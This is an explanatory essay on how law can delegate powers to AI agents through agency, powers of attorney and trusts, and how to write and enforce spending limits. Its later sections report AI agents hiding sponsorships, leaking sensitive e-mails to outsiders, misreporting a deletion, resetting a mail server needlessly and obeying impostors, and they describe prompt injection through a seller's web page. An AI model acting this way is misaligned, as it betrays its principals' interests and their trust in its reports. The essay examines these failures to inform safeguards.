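# Delegated legal powers for AI agents that have no rights of their own

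## Legal powers, legal rights and the older forms of delegation

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. People and companies now use such agents to agree to terms, move money and submit forms, although no legal system treats the agents as persons. These acts change the legal position of the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Humans have acted for one another in this way for centuries, and the law governing those relationships supplies most of the concepts for deciding what an AI agent may do and who is responsible for its acts.

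An AI agent can do more than a chatbot because it has access to other software. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent splits a large task into smaller ones, stores information for later, and uses outside programs, for example to search the web or make a payment with the user's credentials. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. In 2026, its agent Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts for a café in Stockholm, as Daily Sabah reported in *Meet Mona*. Mona also obtained an outdoor seating permit through the Swedish police's online service, after the police sent back its sketch of a street it had never seen. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's account of this in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The company gave another agent, Luna, its corporate credit card and told it to create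 a shop in San Francisco for less than $100,000 (SFist, 2026). Larger firms already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026).

### Powers and claims

A bakery might let an AI agent buy ingredients from approved suppliers until 31 December, spending at most $5,000 an order and $20,000 a month. If the agent orders $3,000 of flour from an approved miller and the miller accepts, the bakery owes $3,000 and can demand the flour. The agent owes nothing and can demand nothing. In everyday English, most people would still say that the agent had "the right" to place the order. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) spent much of his career distinguishing the different things that lawyers mean by that word.

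A right in Hohfeld's strict sense, for which he thought "claim" the best synonym, always comes with a duty that someone else owes. If a landowner has a claim that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to stay off. A power is an ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act. The person whose legal relations can be changed has a liability, by which Hohfeld meant exposure to the change, not a debt. Suppose that A writes to B offering to sell a plot of land for $10,000. B has no claim to the land yet, and A has no duty to hand it over, but B can create both by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, that power is worth about $5,000 to B.

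B's power is valuable because B will get the land, but many powers bring their holder nothing. When a purchasing clerk signs an order for shelving in her employer's name, her signature gives the company a duty to pay and a claim to the shelves. The clerk acquires neither, so if the supplier delivers nothing, only the company can sue. She has claims of her own, such as to her wages, but they come from her employment contract, not from her power to sign. An unpaid volunteer could bind the company just as well. Hohfeld described agency in these terms, as a grant of powers to the agent and the creation of matching liabilities in the principal.

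In experiments with AI agents, the agents also make the deals while people or companies hold the resulting rights and duties. Luna hired two full-time shop workers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs employs them. Andon Labs also signed the lease. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them first. The goods and the money went to the employees. One employee had told her agent to buy a present for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office "on behalf of Claude", although Claude has no legal capacity to own them.

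Hohfeld added two more pairs of concepts, and both bear on delegation. A privilege is freedom from a duty, and someone can have a power without the privilege of using it. For example, a landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but owes Y a duty not to. If the landowner sells anyway, the sale takes effect and breaks the promise. An immunity is freedom from someone else's power. The bakery's agent has no immunity, because the bakery can cancel the agent's authority.

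Hohfeld tied legal powers to human will, and lawyers dispute whether software can hold a power as a legal agent or can only be a tool its principal uses to exercise one. Saying that an AI agent has delegated powers means only that its acts can change its principal's legal position, and leaves that dispute open.

### Agency, the power of attorney and the trust

Agency is the most general form of delegation. The standard American definition is in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which describes agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises only when the principal indicates that the agent is to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The Institute is a private body and its text is not legislation, but Kolt calls it the most authoritative on the subject, and the Institute reports that a federal appeals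 court has applied it as the federal common law of agency.

"Fiduciary" means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent whom you send to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty of loyalty even though you got your widgets at the price you expected. The agent must also stay within the authority given, obey lawful instructions, and not use the principal's property or confidential information for private ends. The property belongs to the principal throughout, and contracts the agent makes in the principal's name bind the principal.

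Either side can end an agency by giving the other notice, whatever they had agreed beforehand. Authority also lapses on an agreed date, on the death of either party, and when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the principal no longer consents. For example, a caterer's buyer loses her authority to order food for a wedding once she knows that the couple have called it off. The American Law Institute makes an exception for a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell the borrower's car if the loan isn't repaid. The borrower cannot ordinarily revoke that power, because it exists to protect the lender's interest.

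A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act in stated matters. Americans call the person authorised an attorney-in-fact, who need not be a lawyer. A daughter with a power of attorney over her father's affairs can pay his bills and sign a contract to sell his house. He owns the house until the buyer takes it, the price belongs to him, and the contract binds him. She is his agent and owes him an agent's duties. A bank or land registry can read the document to see what she may do, and where the law requires signed written authority for a transaction, her signature ordinarily does not bind him without it. An agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal permanently loses the mental capacity to do the act in question and the agent learns of it, but a written instrument, known as a durable power of attorney, can keep the authority in force. A durable power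 still ends at the father's death, and he can revoke it for as long as he has the capacity to do so.

A trust works differently because the trustee becomes the legal owner of the property. Suppose a grandmother transfers $200,000 to her brother as trustee to pay for a child's education. He must use the money for the child, who can go to court if he does not. He makes contracts in his own name as trustee, which do not bind the grandmother or the child. Under modern American statutes, creditors can usually collect on these contracts only from the trust property, not from his own, if he disclosed that he was acting as trustee. The grandmother cannot give him orders unless she reserved the power to do so. His death does not end the trust, since a court can appoint a successor. The trust ends on the date or event set in its terms, when its purpose is complete, when the money runs out, or when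 the grandmother revokes it, if she kept that power.

| | Agency | Power of attorney | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the property | The principal | The principal | The trustee, for a beneficiary or a set purpose |
| Who owes the main duties | The agent, to the principal | The attorney-in-fact, to the principal | The trustee, to the beneficiaries |
| Whom contracts bind | The principal | The principal | The trustee, usually only as far as the trust property goes |
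| How it ends | Notice from either side, an agreed date, death, or the principal's loss of capacity | As for agency, except that a durable power survives loss of capacity | Under its own terms, when its purpose or property runs out, or by revocation if the settlor kept that power |

A clerk who signs for her employer has a legal power but no claim to what she obtains by using it. A trustee has an owner's powers and claims, and must use them for someone else's benefit. A trustee must therefore be able to own property, so software without legal personality cannot be one. An AI agent could at most carry out tasks for a human or corporate trustee.

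### When an act binds the principal

Agents often receive incomplete instructions and sometimes ignore the ones they have. Agency law deals with this through the doctrines of actual authority, apparent authority and ratification.

Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on the principal's words or conduct. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the postal service $75, and the instructions don't say which to use. If recent trouble with the post makes UPS look safer, the agent has implied authority to choose it. Implied authority is the part of actual authority that fills gaps in the instructions. An agent who spent $150 would exceed their authority and have to pay the extra $50. That sanction does much to keep human agents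 within their limits, but it has no direct equivalent for software, which has no money of its own.

Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal, reasonably believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that both kinds of authority rest on a reasonable belief that traces back to something the principal did, but differ in whose belief counts. Suppose a restaurant owner introduces Maria to a fish wholesaler as her buyer, but privately tells Maria never to spend more than $500. Maria orders $900 of tuna. The wholesaler neither knows of the limit nor has reason to suspect one, so the owner must pay. Maria has broken her duty to the owner but still bound her to the deal, which illustrates Hohfeld's distinction between power and privilege. If a stranger had merely claimed to buy for the restaurant, the owner would owe nothing, because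 the wholesaler's belief would not trace back to anything she did. Similarly, the bakery's $5,000 limit will not necessarily protect it against a supplier who has never heard of the limit.

Ratification lets a principal approve an unauthorised act after the fact. Suppose a gallery assistant with no authority to buy bids $8,000 for a painting in the gallery's name. The owner could refuse the purchase, but she learns the price and terms and approves it. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes this as a unilateral expression of assent, which binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority at the time. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its reporter, still calls the doctrine "somewhat ragged" in theory. Courts do not infer ratification lightly. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious and affirmative decision by a principal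 with full knowledge of the relevant events. The doctrine also requires that someone acted, or claimed to act, as an agent. In a case over an unauthorised advertising text message, the same court held that a company could not ratify the act of a sender who was not its agent and had not claimed to be.

### Four positions on AI agents

The debate over what legal status to give such software began before the software existed. Kolt identifies Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences as the seminal one. The main positions differ on who would hold the powers and the rights when the bakery's agent orders flour.

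Some lawyers hold that AI agents should have no legal powers and that the law should treat them as tools. On this view, the bakery buys flour through software much as it might by fax, and every legal power in the transaction belongs to the bakery. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, call it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. They write that legal agency extends the principal's legal personality, whereas an agent in computer science is an instrument that adds to what people can do. They use agency law by analogy, to specify harms for engineers to prevent, and they fear that talking about software as a person could lead to liability shields and weaker accountability. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent.

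Under the proposal for delegated powers only, the bakery grants the AI agent a power to buy within stated limits. Orders within those limits bind the bakery, which holds all the resulting rights and can withdraw the power. For a routine flour order, the result is the same as under the tool view. The two differ over an order for $9,000 of saffron, because under the proposal a court would have to ask what authority the agent had and what the supplier could reasonably believe about it. The tool view treats the agent like a fax machine, so those questions don't arise. The law firm Baker McKenzie already advises companies to think in terms of authority, by looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions they gave an agent and at how they presented its authority to others. The firm reads current American law as generally holding the people and companies behind the agent accountable.

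Another proposal is to have the AI agent manage a company. The law already treats companies as persons, so the company would own the flour, owe the price and could sue the miller if the flour never came. The agent would have no rights itself, but it would run a company that does, perhaps with no human making daily decisions.

Other writers favor giving AI agents rights of their own. The agent would buy the flour in its own name, pay from its own funds and go to court on its own behalf. It would also need some of what Hohfeld called immunities, because an owner who could cancel all its rights at will would in effect only be lending them. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would have to accept legal personhood for artificial agents as they became more independent. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have since made an economic case for AI rights.

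## Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

Anyone who grants powers to an AI agent, or drafts a statute about such grants, must first choose whether to treat the software as a tool or apply the law of agency to it. Under either approach, a bakery pays for flour that it wanted and its software ordered. The results can differ when the software orders something the bakery did not want, when a court asks what the bakery knew, and when the company that built the software has interests of its own.

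### The case for treating software as a tool

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, has held the tool view for twenty years. Her 2006 article *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compared a program that makes deals to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* reaches the same conclusion about current AI agents. In a review of that article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), the law professor Eliza Mik quotes its description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this account, the software is not the legal agent of either the developer or the user, however well it works without supervision.

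DeMott's first objection is that both parties to an agency must consent to it, and the bakery's software does not consent to anything, even though the bakery can configure it.

A legal agent must also be a person. Kolt notes that the Restatement defines persons as individuals, organisations, governments and any other entity with "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". The definition does not mention intelligence. Mik adds that legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision, not from computing power or success in a Turing test. Even maritime law, which sometimes makes a ship itself liable, does not treat the ship as a principal or an agent. DeMott points out that a ship does not control the lawyer who defends it in court.

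The remaining obstacles are fiduciary duty and money. Engineers can program software to serve its user, but a court cannot enforce those instructions against the software as a duty. A legal agent is also liable for losses it causes to the principal or to others, so DeMott holds that it must have assets of its own. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because a clerk with no money can be a legal agent. Software still differs from the clerk because it cannot owe a debt, while the clerk can owe the money and pay it from later wages.

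Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland finds the same obstacles in the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), "AI agent" is a functional and technological label, not an accurate legal description. Current systems lack legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property, serve as trustees or bear responsibility.

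Under the tool view, a user such as the bakery lacks a defence for its software that it would have for an employee. An employer is generally not liable when an employee abandons a delivery round for private business and injures someone on the way, which lawyers call a "frolic". DeMott rejects any comparison between that employee and a malfunctioning program, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw the malfunction.

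### Apparent authority without a legal agent

DeMott would still borrow apparent authority from agency law. She suggests that it could supply "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to others as able to act for them. A supplier cannot see the bakery's instructions to its AI agent or check whether the software is following them. If the bakery had presented the software as its buyer, it could not avoid an order by proving that the software had not followed those instructions.

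In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott discussed in 2006, a record company hired singers for recitals that would let audiences compare a live voice with its recordings. The company had told its booking agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised unconditional fees, which were standard in the music business, and the singers did not know about the restriction. The court held the company liable. A company that gives an AI agent the role of a buyer would similarly struggle to rely on a restriction that is unusual for buyers and that it did not disclose to sellers.

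The other case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), limits the doctrine. A man using a Recovery Express e-mail address arranged to buy old railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express had given him the address and let him use its offices, but he held no position there. CSX sued the company and lost. The court reasoned that if an e-mail address were enough, every employee who had one, "down to the night watchman", could bind the company to the same contracts as its president. By the same reasoning, a company e-mail address alone should not be enough to show that an AI agent can bind the company.

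Mik doubts that apparent authority is needed, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable without the doctrine. The doctrine also assumes that the counterparty perceives both a principal and someone acting for it. Mik doubts that a shopper dealing with a bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* treated the airline's chatbot as part of the airline's website. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works unseen in the background or when two AI agents deal with each other.

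Mik's objection is strongest for a company's own website. The bakery's agent writes to outside suppliers and might introduce itself as the bakery's purchasing assistant, in which case a supplier could well think of the agent and the bakery separately. The related doctrine of estoppel could help a supplier who doesn't distinguish them. Under the American Law Institute's text, a person who carelessly lets others believe that a deal is on that person's account can be liable to those who justifiably rely on that belief and would otherwise lose out. A miller who ships flour because the order seems to come from the bakery could therefore rely on estoppel without having any view about who or what wrote the order.

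### The case for legal agency without personality

Samir Chopra and Laurence White make the main case for applying agency law directly to AI systems without requiring legal personhood. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes their 2011 book as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". According to Chopra's summary of an earlier study, they had concluded that the law need not, and should not, treat artificial agents as persons merely to explain the contracts those agents make.

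Their argument begins with a weakness in the comparison to a fax machine. A fax machine transmits terms a human has chosen, but a negotiating program may settle on a price and delivery terms its principal has never seen and would have rejected if asked. That makes it awkward to say the principal agreed to them. If the program had legal authority, the terms would bind the principal because they fell within the authority the principal gave, and deals outside that authority ordinarily would not. Chopra presents this as protecting the people who use such programs and deal with them, not as a benefit to the programs.

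This argument gets some support from an old rule allowing people to make contracts for others that they lack the capacity to make for themselves. If a café owner sends her 16-year-old son to buy a second-hand coffee machine in her name, he can bind her to the contract even though he may be too young to be bound by such a contract himself. DeMott explains that courts consider the principal's capacity rather than the agent's, because the principal will be the party to the contract. The agent needs only minimal physical and mental ability. Conversely, an adult agent cannot give a child principal contractual capacity that the child lacks.

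The rule answers the objection that software cannot act for others because it cannot make contracts for itself, but leaves open the objection that software is not a person. The café owner's son can own property and agree to run the errand. Chopra and White themselves count children and the mentally incapacitated as legal persons, even though they may need others to exercise their legal capacities for them. The Restatement waives the requirement of contractual capacity only for persons, so a court could not extend the rule to software without changing the law. A legislature could make that change, and the reason behind the rule would support it, since an AI agent's principal is also the party bound by the contract.

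A legislature would then have to define the software's authority. Actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and Kolt calls the question of what an AI agent "believes" difficult and controversial. A statute could instead define authority by the written grant, or by what a reasonable human buyer would have understood from the same instructions.

Some proposals attribute an AI agent's acts to people without making the agent a person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attribution through agency law can achieve the practical results that advocates of AI personhood want, without granting personhood or moral standing. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes a hybrid in which users are responsible for their AI models as they would be for tools, unless a model wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the developer's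 standing instructions and the user's own prompts would define that scope. A user who asked for a plane ticket would not automatically be responsible if the model tried to obtain it by kidnapping an airline executive's son. Courts would decide case by case whether the user or the developer is liable.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors would go further and impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them persons, according to the summary of their work in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. DeMott's definitional argument shows that courts applying the existing common law cannot simply assume that an AI system can be an agent, but it doesn't defeat proposals that rest on new legislation.

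### Who controls the software

Agency also requires that the principal have a right to control the agent. In *Batzel v. Smith*, another case in DeMott's 2006 article, a company gave $8,000 to sponsor a website whose operator published an allegedly defamatory message. Although the company hoped to benefit from the website, it had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its agent.

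Several companies may each control part of an AI agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) lists the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product around it, the providers of the tools it uses, and the user. The bakery may choose the approved suppliers and the spending limits, but it cannot inspect or change the model's training, and it may never see the standing instructions the software vendor has added.

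Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the developers of AI agents. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because they have persistent and extensive influence over the agent that is mostly hidden from the user. Stocker and Lehr's *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) had already used the term for developers, platforms and advertisers. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer who configures a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. A human buying agent who took secret commissions would breach the duty of loyalty and might have to hand them over. When the agent is software, the commission goes to the developer, who may owe the shopper no such duty. Lee would keep agency law and adapt existing fiduciary duties to cover developers.

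It may be simpler to make the company that supplies the service the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the Cheong paper, uses the example of a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would take full responsibility for what its software did. The software could not be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests before LitAI's. By contrast, when a traveller books a flight through an airline's own AI agent, the software acts for the airline and the traveller is the counterparty.

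The bakery could use the LitAI arrangement without new legislation by hiring a vendor that agrees to act as its purchasing agent. But vendors have little reason to agree to this. According to the draft, providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and require arbitration.

### Loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience

Cheong and colleagues also compare AI agents with four duties that human agents owe and conclude that the software cannot reliably fulfil any of them. On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Outsiders can also redirect an agent. In another experiment, AI agents disclosed 124 e-mails containing sensitive information, such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent. Training an agent to obey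 only its user would not safely solve this, because the agent might then ignore the developer's safety restrictions and help the user commit crimes.

The duty of disclosure requires an agent to tell the principal the facts that matter. One AI agent told a researcher it had deleted names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Costs are hard to disclose in advance because the amount of text a model processes can vary thirtyfold between attempts at the same coding task. According to The Regulatory Review, Desai and Riedl want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting and their behaviour afterwards. Cheong and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning can be plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer.

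Courts judge an agent's care by what a reasonable agent in the same role would have done. Licensing exams, professional codes and malpractice cases supply that standard for lawyers and brokers, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models but don't establish what counts as acceptable conduct. A court would not always need such a standard, because some conduct would be careless in any profession, as when one AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single e-mail.

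Obedience requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions and to know who the principal is. Models miss more instructions as the number of constraints grows. In one test, an impostor gained administrator access to a system by copying the owner's display name in a new channel.

These failures are good reasons to limit what an AI agent may do, but they do not prove that software cannot be a legal agent. Human agents also take bribes and ignore instructions, and the law still treats them as agents who have broken their duties. Better models may make some of the failures rarer, but enforcement is a harder problem. Cheong and colleagues argue that human agents comply partly because they have money, a reputation and their freedom to lose, and that software has none of these.

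Kolt reaches a similar conclusion about incentives. An employer can offer a salesperson a share of the profits or threaten dismissal, but money does not, by default, motivate an AI agent. Programming it to seek money for itself would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Incentives also address a lack of motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent misunderstands the refund policy.

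Kolt thinks monitoring will also work less well. AI agents can act too quickly and too often for people to check everything they do, and their behaviour can be hard to predict. A company could use other AI systems to monitor them, but those systems may have the same weaknesses. Even a good monitor only identifies problems, and someone must still stop them.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about engineering. They argue that client-server architecture, in which one program must ask another computer to carry out its requests, can address some of these concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines humans. The bakery's payment server could refuse every order above $5,000, whatever the AI agent tried, whereas a human buyer with the company chequebook stays below the limit only because she chooses to. But the server cannot tell whether $4,000 of flour was a sensible purchase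 or whether the vendor's hidden instructions favoured a particular mill. Engineering can therefore replace much of the duty to obey fixed limits, though less of the duties of loyalty and care.

### What the principal would count as knowing

Under the doctrine of imputed knowledge, a principal has notice of facts that its agent knows, if those facts are material to the agent's duties. Suppose a human buyer for the bakery reads a miller's warning that a batch of flour may contain traces of almond, and forgets to pass it on. If a customer with an allergy then falls ill and sues, the bakery cannot defend itself by saying that the owner never saw the warning. The customer does not have to prove what the owner personally knew.

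DeMott uses this doctrine to show that recognising AI systems as legal agents could have awkward consequences. As Mik explains the argument, companies that develop or deploy an AI agent could be treated as knowing all the material information that the software had available, processed or inferred, and perhaps what it could reasonably have inferred. DeMott also sees an advantage, because the doctrine could "simplify litigation" over systems whose inner workings are opaque. Mik urges caution because courts developed the doctrine for human memory. Information in a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, is difficult to extract. Kolt describes how to find out what an AI agent knows, and whether it reports this accurately, as an open scientific question.

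How hard it is to decide whether the bakery had notice depends on where the information was. If the bakery's AI agent opened the miller's warning, a record would probably show it, and treating the bakery as having notice would be no harsher than the rule for a human buyer. The question is harder if the agent received two laboratory reports from which a chemist could have deduced the contamination, because an ordinary buyer would not have made the connection but the model might have been able to. The information might also have been in the model's training data, in an old news story about almonds at the same mill. If that were enough for notice, the bakery would count as knowing much of what anyone had ever published about its suppliers. Requiring that facts be material to the agent's work would not prevent this, because the safety of flour is material to buying it.

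A workable rule would probably cover only information that the agent received or recorded while working for the bakery. Courts would need logs to apply it, because an agent's report of what it has kept can be wrong, as it was for the agent that reported deleting the names.

If the law treats software as a tool, there is no agent whose knowledge can be imputed to the company using it. When a company lets software read all its supplier e-mail, there may be no human employee who read a supplier's warning. Unless some other rule treats delivery of the e-mail as notice, the company could then avoid being legally aware of the warning because it automated its inbox. This is a good reason to apply the doctrine of imputed knowledge to messages an AI agent handles, even if the law treats the agent as a tool in other respects.

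### What the choice changes in practice

For routine purchases, the choice makes little difference. Nor does it affect the promises that the vendor made in its contract with the bakery.

The tool view and agency law can give different results when the AI agent finds a spice importer online and orders $9,000 of saffron from the bakery's e-mail address. The importer has never dealt with the bakery and knows nothing of its limits. On the tool view, the bakery's own equipment sent the order, so the order binds the bakery unless contract law provides an excuse, such as a mistake the importer should have noticed. Under agency law, the software had no actual authority. The *CSX* decision suggests that the e-mail address alone would not create apparent authority either, so the importer might have no contract to enforce.

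Agency law could therefore favour the bakery over the importer. The bakery might even be able to wait and ratify the order only if the price of saffron rose, provided the importer had not withdrawn first. On the tool view the bakery could not do this, because the order would have been its own from the start. If the bakery had instead told a regular supplier to accept whatever the AI agent ordered, it would probably have to pay on either view.

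The bakery cannot be sure which approach a court will take, so it should assume that any order its software can send might bind it, and have its payment system block the ones it does not want. It should also tell suppliers in writing about the limits on the software's orders, because a supplier who knows an order exceeds them will find that order hard to enforce under either approach.

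## Writing the grant of authority and proving it to others

A bakery that caps its AI agent at $5,000 an order can put the cap in a document that suppliers read, in the instructions it gives the model, or in the settings of its payment system. Each protects the bakery differently. Lawyers have the most experience with the document, in the form of the power of attorney.

### The terms of the grant

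A power of attorney can be general or limited. A woman going abroad for a year might give her sister general authority over her bank accounts, taxes and flat. If she only needs someone to sell her car, she can sign a limited power that names the car, sets a minimum price and lapses on 1 June. The limited power is safer for her and easier for the buyer to check, since he only has to compare the document with the sale.

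General grants are risky because people who grant authority to do "everything I could do" rarely think through what that covers. The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model statute that more than half of the American states have enacted, limits what such words grant. They give the agent authority over many subjects, including property, banking, insurance and taxes. But the agent can make gifts, create or revoke a living trust, change who will receive a life insurance payout, or delegate the authority to someone else only if the document expressly grants that power. An agent who can make gifts could give away everything the principal owns, and one who can change beneficiaries could redirect an inheritance without the family finding out until the principal has died.

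The Act does not govern the bakery's grant. Under the Act, an agent must be a person and a principal must be an individual, so a bakery that is a company could not use it even to appoint a human buyer. The drafting method is still useful because it keeps the most dangerous acts outside the grant, however broad the general wording is.

The bakery needs its own list of dangerous acts because the Act's drafters had families in mind. Under the Act, an agent with general authority over banking may borrow money in the principal's name, and one with general authority over real estate may sign a lease. A daughter managing her father's affairs might need both powers, but an AI agent that buys flour needs neither and could use either to get around the bakery's caps. For example, a five-year lease on a storage unit would cost $54,000 and run long past 31 December, even though the rent of $900 a month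 looks like a small purchase.

The bakery's grant could contain these terms:

| Term | What the grant provides | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buying ingredients for the bakery's own baking | The owner's review of orders |
| Suppliers | Only those on an attached list, which only the owner can change | A payment system that pays no one else |
| Order cap | $5,000 including tax and delivery; all orders to one supplier on the same day count as one order | The payment system |
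| Monthly cap | $20,000 a calendar month, counted when the agent places the order | A running total kept outside the model |
| End date | 31 December, with no deliveries due after that date | An expiry date on the agent's credentials |
| Forbidden acts | Borrowing, leasing, guaranteeing debts, and passing the authority on to another agent | No access to the accounts and services needed |
| Incidental acts | Asking for quotes, choosing delivery times, reporting missing goods | The owner's review of messages |
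| Doubtful cases | The agent stops and asks the owner | An approval step before the order goes out |

Some of the details close loopholes. Without the same-day rule, the agent could buy $9,000 of saffron in two orders of $4,500. If the monthly cap counted payments instead of orders, and suppliers allowed 30 days to pay, the agent could order far more than $20,000 of ingredients before the first payment counted toward the cap. The ban on borrowing should say that a supplier's ordinary 30-day payment terms do not count as a loan, or the agent would break it with almost every order.

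### Implied authority and the ticket to Japan

No grant can list every step of a task, so agency law fills the gaps with implied authority. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which the court held that an agent's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. The bakery's agent would similarly have authority to choose a delivery time for flour, even if the grant did not mention it. Detailed instructions leave less room for implied authority. A principal who grants wide discretion has to accept the agent's reasonable choices, even those she later regrets.

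Software can fill the gaps in an instruction badly. Desai and Riedl borrow an example from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a user tells an AI agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys a ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The ticket serves the stated goal, but a human assistant would know that Japanese cheesecake is a style of cake, that the supermarket sells cream cheese and eggs, and that hardly anyone would pay for a flight to make one. Under agency law, the ticket would fall outside the assistant's authority because no reasonable person would believe that the user had consented to it. But that rule only determines who is responsible after the purchase, and doesn't help software understand the request.

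The value alignment problem is computer scientists' term for the difference between what people specify and what they want. Desai and Riedl illustrate it with a self-driving car. The passenger may not have said whether to take the fastest route, take the shortest one or avoid tolls, and a car told only to be safe could stay in the garage. An AI agent told only not to overspend could order nothing and leave the bakery without flour. The grant therefore has to state a purpose as well as prohibitions.

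The bakery's $5,000 cap would not stop the agent from buying a ticket to Japan, since many tickets cost less than that. The supplier list would, because it includes no airlines. But lists can be too strict. If the approved miller runs out of flour, the agent cannot buy a sack from the wholesaler across the street, even though the owner would obviously want it to. A human buyer would use her judgement or call the owner.

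The rule for doubtful cases lets the AI agent ring the owner too. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a similar policy, under which an agent needs human approval to use anything that its principal has neither allowed nor forbidden. They warn that frequent requests can cause "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them properly. If the owner gets thirty requests a week to approve a different brand of sugar, she may well approve the request for the saffron without reading it properly. She would do better to widen the list of routine purchases so that the agent asks her only about unusual ones.

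### Limits inside and outside the model

The simplest way to give an AI agent its limits is to type them into its instructions. The model processes these together with everything else it reads, including suppliers' e-mails and web pages. A dishonest seller could hide a false notice on its page that the bakery had raised the cap to $50,000, a trick known as prompt injection. Ordinary language is also imprecise, and a phrase like "sensitive data" can change meaning with context, as South and colleagues point out. They conclude that such instructions are not reliable enough to be the only limit on an agent.

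Their example is an agent that books a flight. The traveller could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget. It would be safer to authorise the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. The agent could still make mistakes, but it could not spend more than the limit.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it buy something, a developer connects it to an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for requests between programs. The developer gives the model a description of the purchase API that lists the fields it must fill in, such as the product and the delivery address. When the model produces text in that format, ordinary software sends the request to the seller's server, which asks the card company for payment. The card company approves or declines the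 payment, and nothing the model writes in the request can raise the card's limit.

Desai and Riedl describe a historian, Marla, who asks an AI agent to acquire any references it can find on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price has reached $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. It tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment, and the agent reports that it failed.

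The example supports the paper's argument that software architecture can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a human one, because a declined payment prevents a purchase, while legal penalties come only after one. The paper adds that an AI agent cannot buy even two pints of blueberries unless the seller cooperates.

The $24 million book is an easy case because the price was more than the card company would lend. A copy at $9,000 might well have gone through. The card company sets its limit to protect itself, so a principal who wants a lower limit has to set it herself. In a more cautious version of the story, Marla's bank alerts her to any transaction above $250 and she can dispute the charge. The alert helps only if she sees it, and by then the agent has already placed the order.

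A spending limit also does not stop the agent from making promises. If the bakery's agent can send e-mail freely, it could accept an importer's offer of $9,000 worth of saffron. The limit would block the payment, but the importer might still have a contract it could enforce in court. To prevent this, the bakery could require the agent to order through a form that checks the supplier and the amount, and hold back any other message that accepts an offer.

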